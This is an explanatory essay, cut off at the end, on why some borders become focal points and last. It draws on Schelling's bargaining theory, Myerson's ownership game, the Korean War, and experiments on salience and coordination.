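# Why some borders become focal points and last

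## Why drawing a border is a coordination problem

Many borders follow rivers, ridges or the edges of old provinces and colonies, partly for practical reasons. A river, for example, is easy to find and hard to cross. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, offers another reason. The American economist Thomas Schelling (1980) argued in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that rivals who cannot settle a dispute in words often stop at a line that stands out to both, because each expects the other to stop there.

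Two governments that claim the same valley each want as much of it as they can get, but usually neither wants a war over it. Both would accept any line within a certain range rather than fight, from the worst split one side would take to the worst split the other would take. Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that such a range has "no resting place", because at every line in it, at least one side would have given up a little more to avoid a war, and the other side knows it.

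Yet rivals do settle somewhere. Schelling's 1956 essay explained this by commitment. A side that visibly gives up its freedom to retreat, like a general who burns the bridges behind his troops, forces the other side to choose between conceding and fighting. If both sides make incompatible commitments, they end up in the clash both wanted to avoid. His 1960 book added an explanation based on expectations. He developed it for tacit bargaining, in which the sides bargain through actions and expectations with little or no communication. Armies at war bargain this way, as do neighbours who are not on speaking terms.

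### Two claimants and one asset

In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Roger Myerson (2009) models ownership as a simple game. Two players are near a valuable asset, and each either claims it or defers without knowing what the other will do. If only one player claims the asset, that player gets it, for a payoff of 99. If both claim it, they fight and each loses 1. If both defer, neither gets anything. The table lists player 1's payoff first.

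| | Player 2 claims | Player 2 defers |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 claims** | −1, −1 | 99, 0 |
| **Player 1 defers** | 0, 99 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Suppose both players expect player 1 to claim the asset and player 2 to defer. Player 1 gets 99 and cannot do better. Player 2 gets 0 but would get −1 by claiming. Both therefore act as expected, and Myerson interprets this equilibrium as a model of player 1 owning the asset. Player 2 owning it is also an equilibrium, and because the payoffs are symmetrical, they don't favour either owner.

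There is one more equilibrium, in which both players choose at random whether to claim. Say player 2 claims with probability q. Claiming then earns player 1 an average of 99(1 − q) − q, or 99 − 100q, while deferring earns 0. Player 1 is willing to choose at random only when the two are equal, which happens when q is 0.99. The same holds with the players reversed, so each claims with probability 0.99. They clash in about 98 rounds out of 100, and in about two rounds one of them takes the asset unopposed. Each player's rare gains of 99 exactly offset the frequent losses of 1, so the expected payoff is zero. A more damaging fight would make clashes rarer without making anyone better off. If each player lost 99 in a clash instead of 1, each would claim half the time and still have an expected payoff of zero. Myerson interprets this equilibrium as a society in which property rights are ill-defined.

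The players are equally rational in all three equilibria and the prize is the same, so only their expectations differ. A mutual friend could therefore settle the matter by tossing a coin, even with no means of enforcing the result, because the loser would fear a clash and the winner would expect no challenge. This works only as long as both players accept the friend's authority and treat the toss as final, since otherwise the loser would ask for another.

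The coin toss supplies what Schelling called a focal point, an outcome that people expect each other to choose because it stands out, although other outcomes would work as well. An outcome is salient if it stands out to the parties concerned for any reason, such as precedent, symmetry, a feature of the landscape or the alphabet. Salience depends on the audience as well as the object. Schelling wrote that prominence "depends on time and place and who the people are".

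Myerson's players fight over the whole asset, whereas a border usually leaves both sides with something. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to their shared economics prize, describes two countries that dispute a patch of territory and must each decide whether to mobilise an army. If neither mobilises, they will probably divide the land peacefully. If both do, they will probably fight, which is the worst result for each. If only one does, it takes everything without a battle. Peaceful division is attractive but is not an equilibrium, because either country would gain by mobilising alone. Once one country can commit to mobilising whenever the other does, the other no longer gains by mobilising, and peaceful division becomes stable. A shared border therefore depends on some readiness to resist,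 and the two countries must still settle where to put it.

### A strip a hundred kilometres long

Suppose that both sides will resist, and that the land in dispute is a strip 100 kilometres long, with one army at the western end and one at the eastern. The commanders cannot talk to each other. Each names a stopping line at a whole kilometre, counted from the west, and sends troops to hold everything up to it. If the two areas overlap, the troops meet and fight. If they leave a gap, both armies push into the empty ground and fight there. Only when the commanders name the same line does each keep the land on its own side. (The set-up simplifies a map puzzle of Schelling's about two commanders.)

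The strip has 99 interior lines, and a match on any of them is an equilibrium, even if it divides the land very unevenly. If East stops at kilometre 3, West gets three kilometres by naming 3 and nothing by naming any other line. Knowing that every line would work doesn't help either side choose one. Two commanders who choose uniformly at random match one time in 99, and each expects about half a kilometre. They do worse in the equilibrium where both randomise over all 99 lines. There, each must name a line with a probability inversely proportional to the land it would give the other side. Both therefore favour lines that suit themselves, they match only about once in 260 attempts, and each expects less than 200 metres.

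Suppose a single river crosses the strip at kilometre 30, which gives West the smaller share and so a reason to hesitate. If West thinks that East will name the river with probability p and will otherwise pick blindly among the other 98 lines, naming the river is worth 30p to West. West's best alternative is to claim the most land by naming kilometre 99, which is worth 99(1 − p)/98. The river is the better choice once p exceeds about 3 per cent. For East, which stands to gain 70 kilometres, the threshold is below 1.5 per cent. Each commander will therefore name the river on even a faint suspicion that the other has noticed it, and each can work out that the other is in the same position. They match, and West gets 30 kilometres, with no way to propose a fairer line.

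Coordination is harder when two features compete. The strip also has a conspicuous midpoint at kilometre 50. If West believes that East will name either the river or the midpoint, West does better to name the river only when the probability that East will name it is above 62.5 per cent. East prefers the river and may be less tempted by the midpoint, but neither commander can be sure how the other weighs the two. A landscape with five rivers may be as hard to divide as one with none, so Schelling asked that a focal point be unique as well as prominent.

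### From a stopping line to a border

A border has to hold for years, much longer than the day or season for which commanders need a line, and neighbours may be tempted to test it. Myerson argues that a state will defend even a scrap of territory because a weak response could lead other states to expect it to surrender much more without a fight. That readiness keeps the peace only if the neighbours agree where the border runs. If they disagree, a patrol that one government regards as defence looks like an invasion to the other. On this account, agreement about the location matters more than the location itself, so an accident of history can fix a border that has no other merit today.

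Lawyers distinguish two stages in agreeing on a border. Delimitation fixes it in a text or on a map, and demarcation marks it on the ground. The International Court of Justice (2002) applied this distinction to the land border between Cameroon and Nigeria. Colonial-era documents had already delimited that border, but the Court still had to examine seventeen disputed points along it. Even a river conspicuous enough to stop two armies can be too vague for a surveyor. Near the village of Limani, for example, the text ran the border along "a river", but the area has several channels. Nigeria wanted the southernmost and Cameroon the second from the north. The Court rejected both and chose another channel that fitted the description.

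Other kinds of line have similar problems. A watershed is the line along high ground from which water drains to opposite sides. The British boundary surveyor Thomas Holdich warned in 1899 that the watershed and the highest ridge of a mountain range usually differ, and that a treaty that failed to choose between them invited conflict. An administrative boundary is a line that once divided provinces, colonies, counties or states. Cameroon relied on such a line before the Court, one that Britain had described in 1946 to separate the northern and southern parts of a territory it ruled. Cameroon argued that this line became an international border when British rule ended in 1961.

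Even a border defined by geometry can cause problems. Pennsylvania's colonial founders set its southern boundary at 40 degrees north, but Philadelphia, its main city, turned out to lie south of that line. The settlement that followed required a circle with a twelve-mile radius around New Castle, a town with no obvious centre. Surveyors eventually centred the circle on the courthouse cupola, but it left a thin wedge of land outside Pennsylvania, Maryland and Delaware. Delaware did not acquire the wedge until 1921.

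### Exact lines are recent

Rulers have not always wanted this much precision. In 1875 a British official, D. D. Daly, asked in several Malay principalities where their territory ended. One answer was where the river's fresh water met the salt. Another was as far away as people could hear a gunshot from a particular hill. A third was near enough that a traveller who washed his hair before setting out would arrive with it still wet. *The rise of linear borders in world politics* (Goettlich 2019) uses such cases to distinguish territory, which rulers in many ages have claimed, from the expectation that it must end at an exact line. Historians often treat the two as one. Until at least the mid-nineteenth century, most frontiers in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America had no agreed line. The Ottomans and Habsburgs agreed on a linear border in 1699, but the Ottomans and Persians had none until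 1914, and most of the border between Saudi Arabia and Yemen remained undefined until 2000.

Scholars disagree about where the practice of drawing exact borders began. Goettlich (2025), in *Borders and long-term change in international order*, traces its first systematic use to the European colonies of seventeenth-century North America and its worldwide spread to the nineteenth century. Mukoyama (2022), in *The Eastern cousins of European sovereign states*, finds that the domains of Japan in the Edo period, which ended in the 1860s, were already well on the way to becoming demarcated and mutually exclusive territories. Japan's case is evidence against the view that exact borders were purely a European or colonial export, but it is consistent with their spreading worldwide only in the nineteenth century.

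This history changes the size of the coordination problem. Negotiators who think of land as a set of provinces or counties can divide it in only a limited number of ways. If four counties fill the 100-kilometre strip and the commanders can hand over only whole counties, three lines are possible and a blind guess succeeds one time in three. Latitude, longitude and good maps make land infinitely divisible, as Goettlich observes, so there are many more possible lines. Two rulers separated by a frontier zone may quarrel over it, but they do not need to settle on a single line through it.

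States now expect a line even where they have failed to agree on one. In June 2020 Chinese and Indian soldiers fought with fists, stones and clubs above the Galwan River in the Himalayas, the first deadly clash between the two armies in almost fifty years. According to Goettlich's *From Frontiers to Borders*, many senior Indian officers thought a major cause was that the two governments had never officially agreed on or marked the Line of Actual Control, which separates their forces there. The clash fits Myerson's argument about neighbours who disagree about where their border lies. But it may have had several causes, and Goettlich is wary of treating precision as the solution to vague colonial borders, since the demand for precise borders was itself central to colonial rule in much of the world.

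### Choice, survival and protection

Why the parties choose a border, why it lasts and whom it protects are separate questions. Salience bears most directly on the first, but it isn't the only possible explanation. The parties may have settled on a river because one side had a stronger army, because of a prior commitment, or because the river was convenient.

Explaining why a border lasts takes separate evidence from explaining why it was drawn where it was. Once neighbours expect a line, each has reason to defend it for fear of looking weak. That reason applies as much to a line that an official drew with a ruler as to one along a mountain range, so a border's age does not show that it was put there because the place was salient.

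A border that is an equilibrium may not protect the people who live along it, because it has to satisfy only the parties who bargain. The partition of India in 1947 divided Punjab and Bengal, where many people held rights over scattered plots of land, and the new border turned ordinary dealings among them into crimes. British and French officials described part of what is now the border between Cameroon and Nigeria as following the Keraua river to a confluence in the mountains, and noted in the text that this line cut the village of Keraua in two.

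## Schelling's account of rivers, parallels and old boundaries

Before Schelling applied his idea to armies, he tested it on an informal group of respondents, at least some of them in New Haven, Connecticut. He describes the results in chapter 3 of *The Strategy of Conflict*. In the simplest puzzles, respondents had to match one another's answers without communicating, and any answer would do as long as the others gave it too. Asked to name heads or tails, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. Asked to tick one of sixteen squares in a four-by-four grid, 24 of 41 ticked the top-left square, compared with the two or three expected from random guessing.

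In another puzzle, two parachutists land separately with copies of the same map and must find each other quickly. Seven of eight respondents chose the bridge. When Schelling changed the map to show one house and many crossroads, eleven people chose the house and would have met there, while four each chose a different crossroads. When the map had many houses and one crossroads, most people chose the crossroads.

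### Puzzles with a better and a worse side

A border usually suits one side better than the other, so Schelling also set puzzles in which the players wanted different things but got nothing, or were penalized, if their answers didn't fit together. The table lists five of these puzzles.

| Puzzle | Commonest answer | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Name heads or tails. A match on heads pays A $3 and B $2; a match on tails pays A $2 and B $3. | Heads | 16 of 22 As, 15 of 22 Bs |
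| Three players, A, B and C, each write the three letters in some order. If all the lists match, the player whose letter comes first gets $3, the second $2 and the third $1. | A, B, C | 9 of 12 As, 10 of 12 Bs, 14 of 16 Cs |
| Two players each claim part of $100. They get what they claimed if the total is no more than $100. | $50 | 36 of 40 |
| Two people with incomes of $100 and $150 must share a $25 tax. | $10 and $15 | 7 of 10 with the lower income, 5 of 6 with the higher |
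| The owner and the finder of a lost $16 must agree on shares, after a mediator has suggested $11 and $5. | $11 and $5 | all 8 owners, all 7 finders |

Most of the players on the worse side accepted the smaller prize. Fourteen of the sixteen Cs put their own letter last, settling for $1 instead of $3. The Bs who accepted heads were right to do so. Against the As in this sample, a B could expect about $1.45 from choosing heads, compared with about 82 cents from holding out for tails.

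The tax puzzle shows how easily the obvious answer can change. It has the same structure as dividing a sum of money equally, but the mention of incomes led most people to share the tax in proportion to them. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most respondents chose an equal split instead, whether they had the higher or the lower income.

The puzzle about two commanders, which the 100-kilometre strip simplified, was the closest to a border dispute. Respondents saw a map with buildings, several roads and a single river, and each drew the line that one army should occupy. Fourteen respondents on each side drew it exactly along the river. The other fifteen drew fourteen different lines, so 55 of the 56 possible pairings between opponents who avoided the river would have led to a clash. A commander who chose the river would have matched about two in three opponents.

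Schelling's samples were too small and too casually chosen to show how often people coordinate; some groups had fewer than ten members. His results do show that people can coordinate far better than chance using only a map or a list, and that some will accept the smaller share to do it. Later researchers repeated such games under controlled conditions and got mixed results when the players' interests differed.

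### The last obvious place to stop

The respondents only had to draw one line, but a real commander who retreats has to worry about what the enemy will conclude from it. Schelling uses this worry to explain why a retreat can end at a river.

In an invented example, an army stands four kilometres in front of a river, with open country behind it. A battle would leave the front where it was, but would be as bad for each side as losing ten kilometres of land. If both sides expect the retreat to end at the river, the defenders can avoid the battle by giving up four kilometres. They prefer that to fighting, so they fall back.

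The defenders choose differently at the river because nothing in the open country behind them marks another place where anyone would expect them to turn and fight. If they give up another kilometre, the attackers will have no reason to expect a stand at the next one either, and will keep pressing. The defenders would lose more land and probably have to fight anyway, so they do better to fight at the river. The attackers can work this out, and they stop at the river because crossing it would bring them a battle with heavy losses and no land.

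The result depends on what other landmarks are nearby. If a second river ran three kilometres behind the first, the defenders would lose less by falling back to it than by fighting, and the attackers would know this, so the first river would not stop them. The result also depends on whether the attackers can advance to the river without seeming insatiable and halt there without seeming weak. An army that pushes its enemy back to a river has taken something limited. If it crosses, the enemy has to ask where the advance will end, and may decide to resist with full force.

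In Schelling's account, even a river that is easy to cross can stop a retreat if both armies expect the retreat to end there. A row of painted stones would work equally well if both armies had the same expectation about it. A river has the advantage that both can see it and each knows that the other can. But most real rivers also have depth, currents or steep banks that may stop an army. A retreat that ended at a river is therefore weak evidence for Schelling's mechanism unless the river was only a slight military obstacle or an equally good obstacle lay nearby.

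### Differences of kind and differences of degree

In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling (1966) applied the same reasoning to weapons and methods of fighting. The European powers did not use gas against each other's armies in the Second World War. They had signed a protocol against it in 1925, and Schelling thought that fear of retaliation made the promise worth keeping but did not explain why the limit was a complete ban. Enemies can understand the rule "no gas" without discussing it. To permit some gas, they would have had to agree on how much, where and against whom. Nuclear weapons raise the same difficulty, because if one side uses ten, it is hard to see why it should stop before the eleventh.

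A limit of degree is weak because every step past it resembles the step before. An army that has advanced 20 kilometres does hardly anything new by advancing one more, and its enemy cannot easily say when the understanding was broken. But the first bomb on the far side of a river can fall only once, everyone notices it, and afterwards the enemy will expect more.

Schelling described how an enemy might discover a limit on bombing without being told of it. The enemy could put a pin in a map wherever a bomb has fallen. If all the pins lie on one side of a river, anyone can guess the rule, even if the bombers reached the river in only a few places. If the bombers keep to some irregular line instead, the enemy sees a puzzling scatter of pins and cannot respect a limit it has not recognised. Bombers can also keep to a river more easily, because pilots can see it from the air.

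Unlike rivers, parallels of latitude are not physical features. They come from an old way of dividing the circle, and a farmer at 38 degrees north lives much like a neighbour a kilometre away. But parallels are on everybody's map, so two governments that need an arbitrary line can use a round-numbered one, and neither has to accept a line that the other made up.

An old boundary is useful as a focal point even after the government that drew it has disappeared. Schelling noticed that negotiators often copied the terms of an earlier settlement that had no logical bearing on their own. Such a precedent can work even if it is a poor argument, because both sides know about it and each can expect the other to have it in mind. The boundary of an abolished province may no longer separate different laws or taxes, but it may still be the only line through the area that both governments know.

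Schelling gave a similar explanation for why the Geneva rules on prisoners survived the Second World War. Many of the governments that followed them showed little moral restraint elsewhere. But they shared an interest in how captured soldiers were treated, and had neither the time nor the trust to negotiate new terms. The existing code was complete and available, and each side could follow it as long as the other did.

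A national border combines several of these qualities. A river that is also a border, such as the Yalu between North Korea and China, stands out both as a river and as a border. Borders also affect which threats people believe. In *The Art of Commitment*, another chapter of the 1966 book, Schelling observes that nobody imagined Churchill had needed to recalculate before he said that the British would fight on the beaches. Britain might, however, have decided against going to war over the German attack on Poland. Almost everyone expects a country to defend its own soil, but governments have to work to convince others that they will fight for another country.

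### Korea, 1950 to 1953

Korea was Schelling's main example of a large war that both sides kept within limits. The United States and the Soviet Union had divided the peninsula at the 38th parallel in 1945. North Korean troops crossed it on 25 June 1950, and by September they had driven the South Koreans and an American-led United Nations force into a corner around the port of Pusan. A landing at Inchon then cut the North Korean army in two. UN forces crossed the parallel northwards that autumn, and some had reached the Yalu by late November. Chinese troops attacked in strength and drove them back south of the parallel. The UN side recaptured Seoul in March 1951 and soon crossed the parallel again. The front settled near the parallel, and the armistice of July 1953 fixed a line that was based on the front and cuts across the parallel at an angle.

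Armies crossed the 38th parallel, the most famous line in the Korean War, four times in less than a year. UN forces also advanced past the narrow waist of the peninsula to the north, where they would have had a shorter front to defend. Schelling considered the waist the main alternative stopping place, and he thought an advance to it would have been recognisable as a limited one.

Other lines held better. The Yalu failed to keep Chinese troops out of Korea, but the United States did not bomb across it, although an airfield just north of the river differed little militarily from one just south of it. The communist side did not bomb Pusan or attack bases in Japan, and it fired on American ships at sea only from shore batteries. Some of this restraint was due as much to force as to any understanding. Schelling cites the strategist Morton Halperin's view that the Chinese were willing to bomb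 South Korea, but only from North Korean airfields, which UN air attacks kept out of use. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union used nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union never openly sent troops.

Schelling's argument applies only when both sides would rather stop than fight on, so the four crossings of the 38th parallel do not refute it. In June 1950 North Korea hoped to take the whole peninsula. By October the United Nations had endorsed Korea's unification, and its forces had a chance of achieving it. But this condition seriously limits the argument, because the parallel could help the two sides find a place to stop only after the fighting had persuaded them both to look for one.

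China's intervention in Korea fits Schelling's account of stopping places but probably does little to confirm it. China sent a large army after UN forces had passed both the parallel and the waist, which left no other obvious stopping place. But Schelling himself explained the intervention more simply in *Arms and Influence*, saying that China had to act if it wanted to keep the Americans from conquering all of Korea. No single incident or breach of a rule seems to have released China from an obligation to stay out. A government with the same fear would probably have intervened even if it had never thought about stopping places.

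The final line is also ambiguous evidence. In 1960 Schelling called the parallel a powerful focus for a stalemate, and the war did end close to it. But the armistice line did not follow the parallel, as it should have if the parallel had decided the matter. The front may have stopped there because the two armies were about equally strong by then, and the parallel was nearby by coincidence. Or both governments may have lost interest in taking heavy losses to advance once each had roughly the half it started with. The outcome of this one war fits either explanation.

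Schelling's case is stronger for the limits on how the Korean War was fought. Fear of a wider war can explain why the United States held back from attacking China, but not why the bombing stopped at the Yalu rather than thirty kilometres beyond it, or why commanders used enormous quantities of ordinary explosive but no small nuclear bombs. Distinctions that both sides would recognise help explain those choices. The restraint then became a precedent. Schelling thought that the decision not to use nuclear weapons in Korea did much to set them apart from other weapons, and that the war strengthened the habit of treating parallels as dividing lines.

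### When the parties can talk

Commanders who cannot communicate have little choice but to rely on landmarks. Schelling also had to explain why diplomats, who can propose any line, so often settle on the same few.

Even when the two sides can talk, each still knows that the other could give up a little more, which is the difficulty Schelling described in 1956. Neither can learn much from what the other says, because both have reason to overstate what they need. They agree when they reach a point from which neither expects the other to retreat. A party that has demanded 60 per cent can come down to 50 and hold firm. If it comes down to 49, the other side will wonder why that party should not accept 48. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'*, an online essay, makes the same point with a pie. Someone who insisted on at least 52.3 per cent would have to explain the number, but someone who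 asked for half would not.

Schelling took many examples from real bargains. Soon after the Second World War, several Middle Eastern oil agreements converged on equal shares of the proceeds. The countries that funded UNRRA, the wartime relief agency, considered many formulas and settled on 1 per cent of each country's gross national product. But equal shares may also seem fair, and the United States preferred the 1 per cent formula. Fairness and power could therefore explain these results without salience.

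Schelling compared negotiations with the silent puzzles. The players who had to claim parts of $100 could not argue about fairness or put pressure on each other, yet nearly all of them claimed $50. He reasoned that if people can find an outcome together in silence, they must still be able to see it when they talk, though he accepted that they may then settle on a different one. The comparison makes his explanation plausible for negotiations, but it cannot show how much salience contributed to any particular agreement.

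The obvious outcome may greatly favour one side. In 2004 Sudan's government and the southern rebels agreed to share the revenue from southern oil wells equally. The rebels had first demanded 60 per cent for the south, and the government had wanted to keep 90 per cent, leaving the south with 10. The midpoint between those demands was 35 per cent for the south, so an even split was much closer to what the rebels had asked for. Other pressures may have produced that result, but a negotiator who could present 50 per cent as the natural compromise had an advantage over one who had to defend 35.

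For this reason, Schelling thought that negotiators use much of their bargaining skill before the formal talks. Delegates who meet to divide "dues" will think of different precedents from delegates who meet to divide "taxes", and a committee with national income figures in front of it will probably use them. A side that dislikes the obvious answer can also obscure it by raising many other considerations, just as the extra details obscured the obvious answer in the tax puzzle. In a border dispute, the choice of map may matter as much as anything the negotiators say about it.

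### Points and principles

Scholars of diplomacy distinguish a focal point from a focal principle. A focal point, such as a river, a parallel or an equal split, only needs to be conspicuous. A focal principle is a short, familiar statement of what a settlement should achieve, such as "territory for security" or "national self-determination". It gives negotiators a general formula, and they may then need a focal point to settle the details.

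The Bosnian peace talks of 1995 show how little substance a focal point can have. The negotiators were working towards a division that gave 51 per cent of the country to the Bosnian-Croat federation and 49 per cent to the Serbs. According to the American negotiator Richard Holbrooke, the Serbian president, Slobodan Milosevic, at one stage begged for rocks, swamps or hills, as long as they brought the Serb share up to 49 per cent.

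People can agree on a principle and still disagree about what it requires. When Libya and Malta took a dispute over the seabed between them to the International Court of Justice, both wanted an equitable boundary. Malta understood this to mean a line halfway between the two coasts. Libya pointed to a natural rift in the seabed near Malta and to its coastline, which was 192 miles long against Malta's 24. In 1985 the Court rejected the rift argument but gave weight to the difference in coastlines, and put the boundary closer to Malta than to Libya.

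Two principles may also point to incompatible borders. In the dispute over Nagorno-Karabakh, a region inside Azerbaijan with an Armenian population, Armenia appealed to self-determination and Azerbaijan to territorial integrity. Both principles are prominent and appear in the Helsinki Final Act, a 1975 agreement on relations between European states. Their prominence made compromise harder because each side had a well-known reason to reject anything less than its own solution.

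### Naming the line afterwards

There are so many rivers, parallels, principles and precedents that a historian who knows where an army stopped can usually find something notable about the place and call it a focal point. In 1966 Schelling even included "the battle line itself" among the obvious places for a tacit agreement. Two exhausted armies may well find it easiest to stop where they are. But if the front counts as a focal point wherever it is, no ceasefire could count against the theory.

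Schelling wrote that his account of explicit bargaining would be "vague and somewhat mystical" without the evidence from silent games. In an appendix on nuclear weapons, he described a way to test it in advance. Each member of a group would separately write down a limit on the use of such weapons, and they would win a prize if they all wrote the same one. He predicted that people who proposed simple limits, such as no use at all, would find others who agreed with them, while those who proposed elaborate limits would find few or none. The same test could be used for borders. If people who do not know the outcome look at a map and choose the river, and the armies later stop at the hill, the theory has failed in that case.

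One of Schelling's own puzzles shows why this precaution is necessary. He asked respondents to imagine an election in which everyone wanted only to vote for the winner. When Robinson led Jones by 29 votes to 28 on the first ballot, 20 of 22 respondents voted for Robinson. In another version, the two tied for first place. Schelling, who had invented the idea of focal points and written the question, expected the tie to keep respondents from coordinating, but 16 of 18 voted for Jones, apparently because his name came earlier in the list.

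The result is good evidence that people share a sense of what stands out. It is less useful for predicting which line two governments will choose, especially since diplomats and generals may notice different things from students or colleagues in New Haven. A forum commenter on the story *Parable of the Dammed* remarked that no rigid theory defines a focal point and that anything salient may serve. Researchers can reduce the problem by fixing their list of candidate focal points before they look at the outcomes, as some have done with large collections of borders.

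### Moving the river

The story itself raises a different objection, which is that one side can move a river. Two families end a long feud by agreeing on a river as their border. A couple from one family then starts dropping stones into the water every morning. The stones pile up into half a dam, the current wears away the opposite bank, and the border moves with the river.

The story has several endings. In one, the couple works too fast, the other family attacks the dam, and the feud resumes without a river that either side will trust. In another, the couple's descendants continue the work so slowly that nobody notices, and the other family loses its land and dies out. In most versions, both families build dams and then flood walls until they are bankrupt.

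The narrator compares this last ending to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays but only the highest bidder wins. Suppose the disputed land is worth 100 and each family has already spent 90 on its dam, which it can't recover. If another 10 would secure the land, it is worth spending, and the other family then faces the same choice. Each step makes sense by itself, but together the families spend far more than the land is worth.

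One reader objected that a river somebody has tampered with is no longer a focal point, because the families have lost the trust that made it useful. That describes the first ending well. Another reader suggested that each family could pay the other to leave the river alone. The payments might cancel out, and both would save the cost of the dams, but each would have to trust the other to keep its promise.

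The slow ending is a bigger problem for Schelling's account. He preferred limits that differ in kind from their alternatives, partly because a breach is then easy to see. In the story the river remains a clear line and nobody crosses it, but its position changes a few centimetres at a time, and people find such small changes hard to resist. The families could have protected themselves by recording where the river ran on the day of their agreement and treating that line as the border. They would then have needed surveyors and a way to decide what happens when a river moves by itself, as many real rivers have.

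People can also change what stands out. Schelling pointed out in 1960 that a government that wanted more freedom to use nuclear weapons could weaken the distinction between them and ordinary explosives by using them to dig canals and move earth. A government that expects an old provincial boundary to become the obvious border has an easier option, because it can redraw the province before the talks begin without changing the landscape.

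## Laboratory experiments on focal points in human bargaining

Schelling's respondents all knew that they had to match one another, so we cannot tell from their answers how many would have written "heads" anyway. In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) asked some people to give any valid answer to a set of open questions, and paid others if they gave the same answer as an anonymous partner. According to the American Economic Association's *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017), many people who simply had to name a year or an English city wrote the year of their birth or their home town. When people had to match a partner, most wrote 1990, then the current year, and London.

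Mehta and her co-authors distinguished three kinds of salience. An answer has primary salience if it comes to a person's mind without any thought of a partner, as a birth year does. It has secondary salience if the person expects it to come to the partner's mind. It has Schelling salience if a rule singles it out and the person can expect the partner to find the same rule. For someone trying to match a stranger's answer in 1990, the current year was a better choice than their own birth year because the stranger would know it.

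London is harder to classify. A player might name it because it comes readily to other people's minds or because it is the largest city, and the written answer is the same in both cases. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, point out that the 1994 study could not separate these two kinds of salience. They ran a similar experiment with new participants and added a group who earned money by giving a different answer from their partner's. Two people agreed 31 per cent of the time when matching paid and 4 per cent when differing paid. People who merely had to answer fell in between. (Language models matched one another far more often than people did.)

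### Measuring agreement

Researchers often report such results as a coordination index, the probability that two people drawn at random from a group made the same choice. Suppose ten people have three options, and eight choose the first, one the second and one the third. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to draw one person and then another. In 8 × 7 = 56 of them, both people chose the first option. No other draws match, so the index is 56/90, or about 0.62. In general, if n people choose and m of them pick a given option, that option adds m(m − 1)/[n(n − 1)] to the index.

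Blind guessing would give an index of about 0.33 with three options but 0.5 with two. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) therefore also multiply the index by the number of options, so that blind guessing scores about 1 on any question. The ten people in the example score 1.87. Schelling's heads-or-tails question produced a higher index, 0.75, but a lower adjusted score, 1.5, because a coin has only two sides.

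### Levels of reasoning and team reasoning

There are two competing explanations of how people find a focal point. The first assumes levels of reasoning. A level-0 player acts on impulse, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on. If level-0 players favour one option even slightly, players at every higher level will choose it, so a focal point begins as a shared impulse. In the second explanation, called team reasoning, each player asks "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do?" The player looks for a rule that would work if both followed it, and follows it.

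*Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which level-k reasoning and team reasoning lead to different choices. Two players each choose one of three unmarked options and earn nothing unless they match. A match pays each of them 10 on the first option, 10 on the second and 9 on the third. In level-k reasoning, an impulsive player chooses a 10, and players at higher levels do the same. Because nothing distinguishes the two 10s, these players match only half the time and earn 5 on average. Players who reason as a team can see that the 9 is the only option with a unique payoff. If both choose it, they earn 9 every time.

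In *Explaining Focal Points* (2010), Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues compared level-based reasoning with team reasoning, using experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Some participants picked an answer from a list, some guessed what another person would pick, and some tried to match a partner. If people reason in levels, those trying to match should favour the answers that the first two groups pick and guess. If they reason as a team, they may choose the odd one out, even if hardly anyone would pick it for its own sake. The Amsterdam results supported team reasoning and the Nottingham results supported levels, so the researchers concluded that people reason differently in different settings.

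Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, found that players were more likely to reason as a team when the best joint solution also gave them more equal payoffs than the alternatives. They were less likely to do so when both would have earned more by matching on another option, as in the game with two 10s and a 9.

Schelling rejected the explanation based on levels of reasoning. But team reasoning seems to demand a lot from two hostile armies, since each commander would have to treat the enemy as a partner in solving a problem. With levels of reasoning, each commander only has to guess where the enemy is inclined to stop.

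### A difference of ten cents

Every border dispute involves opposing interests, but none of these questions gave the players any. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, introduced conflicts of interest as small as ten cents. Two players each chose X or Y and earned nothing unless they matched. In one version, a match on either letter paid both players $5. In the others, one player earned $5 from a match on X and either $5.10, $6 or $10 from a match on Y, while the other player's payoffs were reversed. The table gives the results as Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) report them in their review *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*.

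| Payoffs from a match | Players who chose X | Chance that two players match |
|---|---|---|
| $5 each | 76% | 64% |
| $5.10 and $5 | 52% | 38% |
| $6 and $5 | 48% | 46% |
| $10 and $5 | 48% | 47% |

When the two players' payoffs differed by only ten cents, they matched less often than if they had tossed coins. The figures imply that about a quarter of the players who stood to gain from X chose it, compared with about three-quarters of those who stood to lose, so greed can't explain the failure. Many players on both sides seem to have chosen the letter that favored the other player. When the difference was a dollar or more, most players on both sides chose the letter that paid them better, which also led to mismatches.

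Depending on their levels of reasoning, two players may both claim the larger prize because each expects the other to give way, or both give way because each expects the other to claim it.

Participants may not think very hard when only ten cents is at stake. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) tested this by running similar games with payoffs at a tenth of the usual level and at three times the usual level. Higher stakes improved coordination when the payoffs were equal, but a thirtyfold increase made no difference when they were unequal.

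Some cues work better than others when players' interests conflict. In a 1993 experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues, two players could earn 600 and 200 points or 200 and 600, depending on which of two outcomes they coordinated on. They reached the outcome that favoured the first player in 19 per cent of games. When that player moved first, the figure rose to 62 per cent, even though the second player chose without learning what the first had done. The order of play singled out one of the two people. Isoni and colleagues suggest in their review that such cues may work better than labels on options because they directly identify who is to get more. In a territorial dispute, a reputation for having been there first might work the same way.

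### Dividing discs on a board

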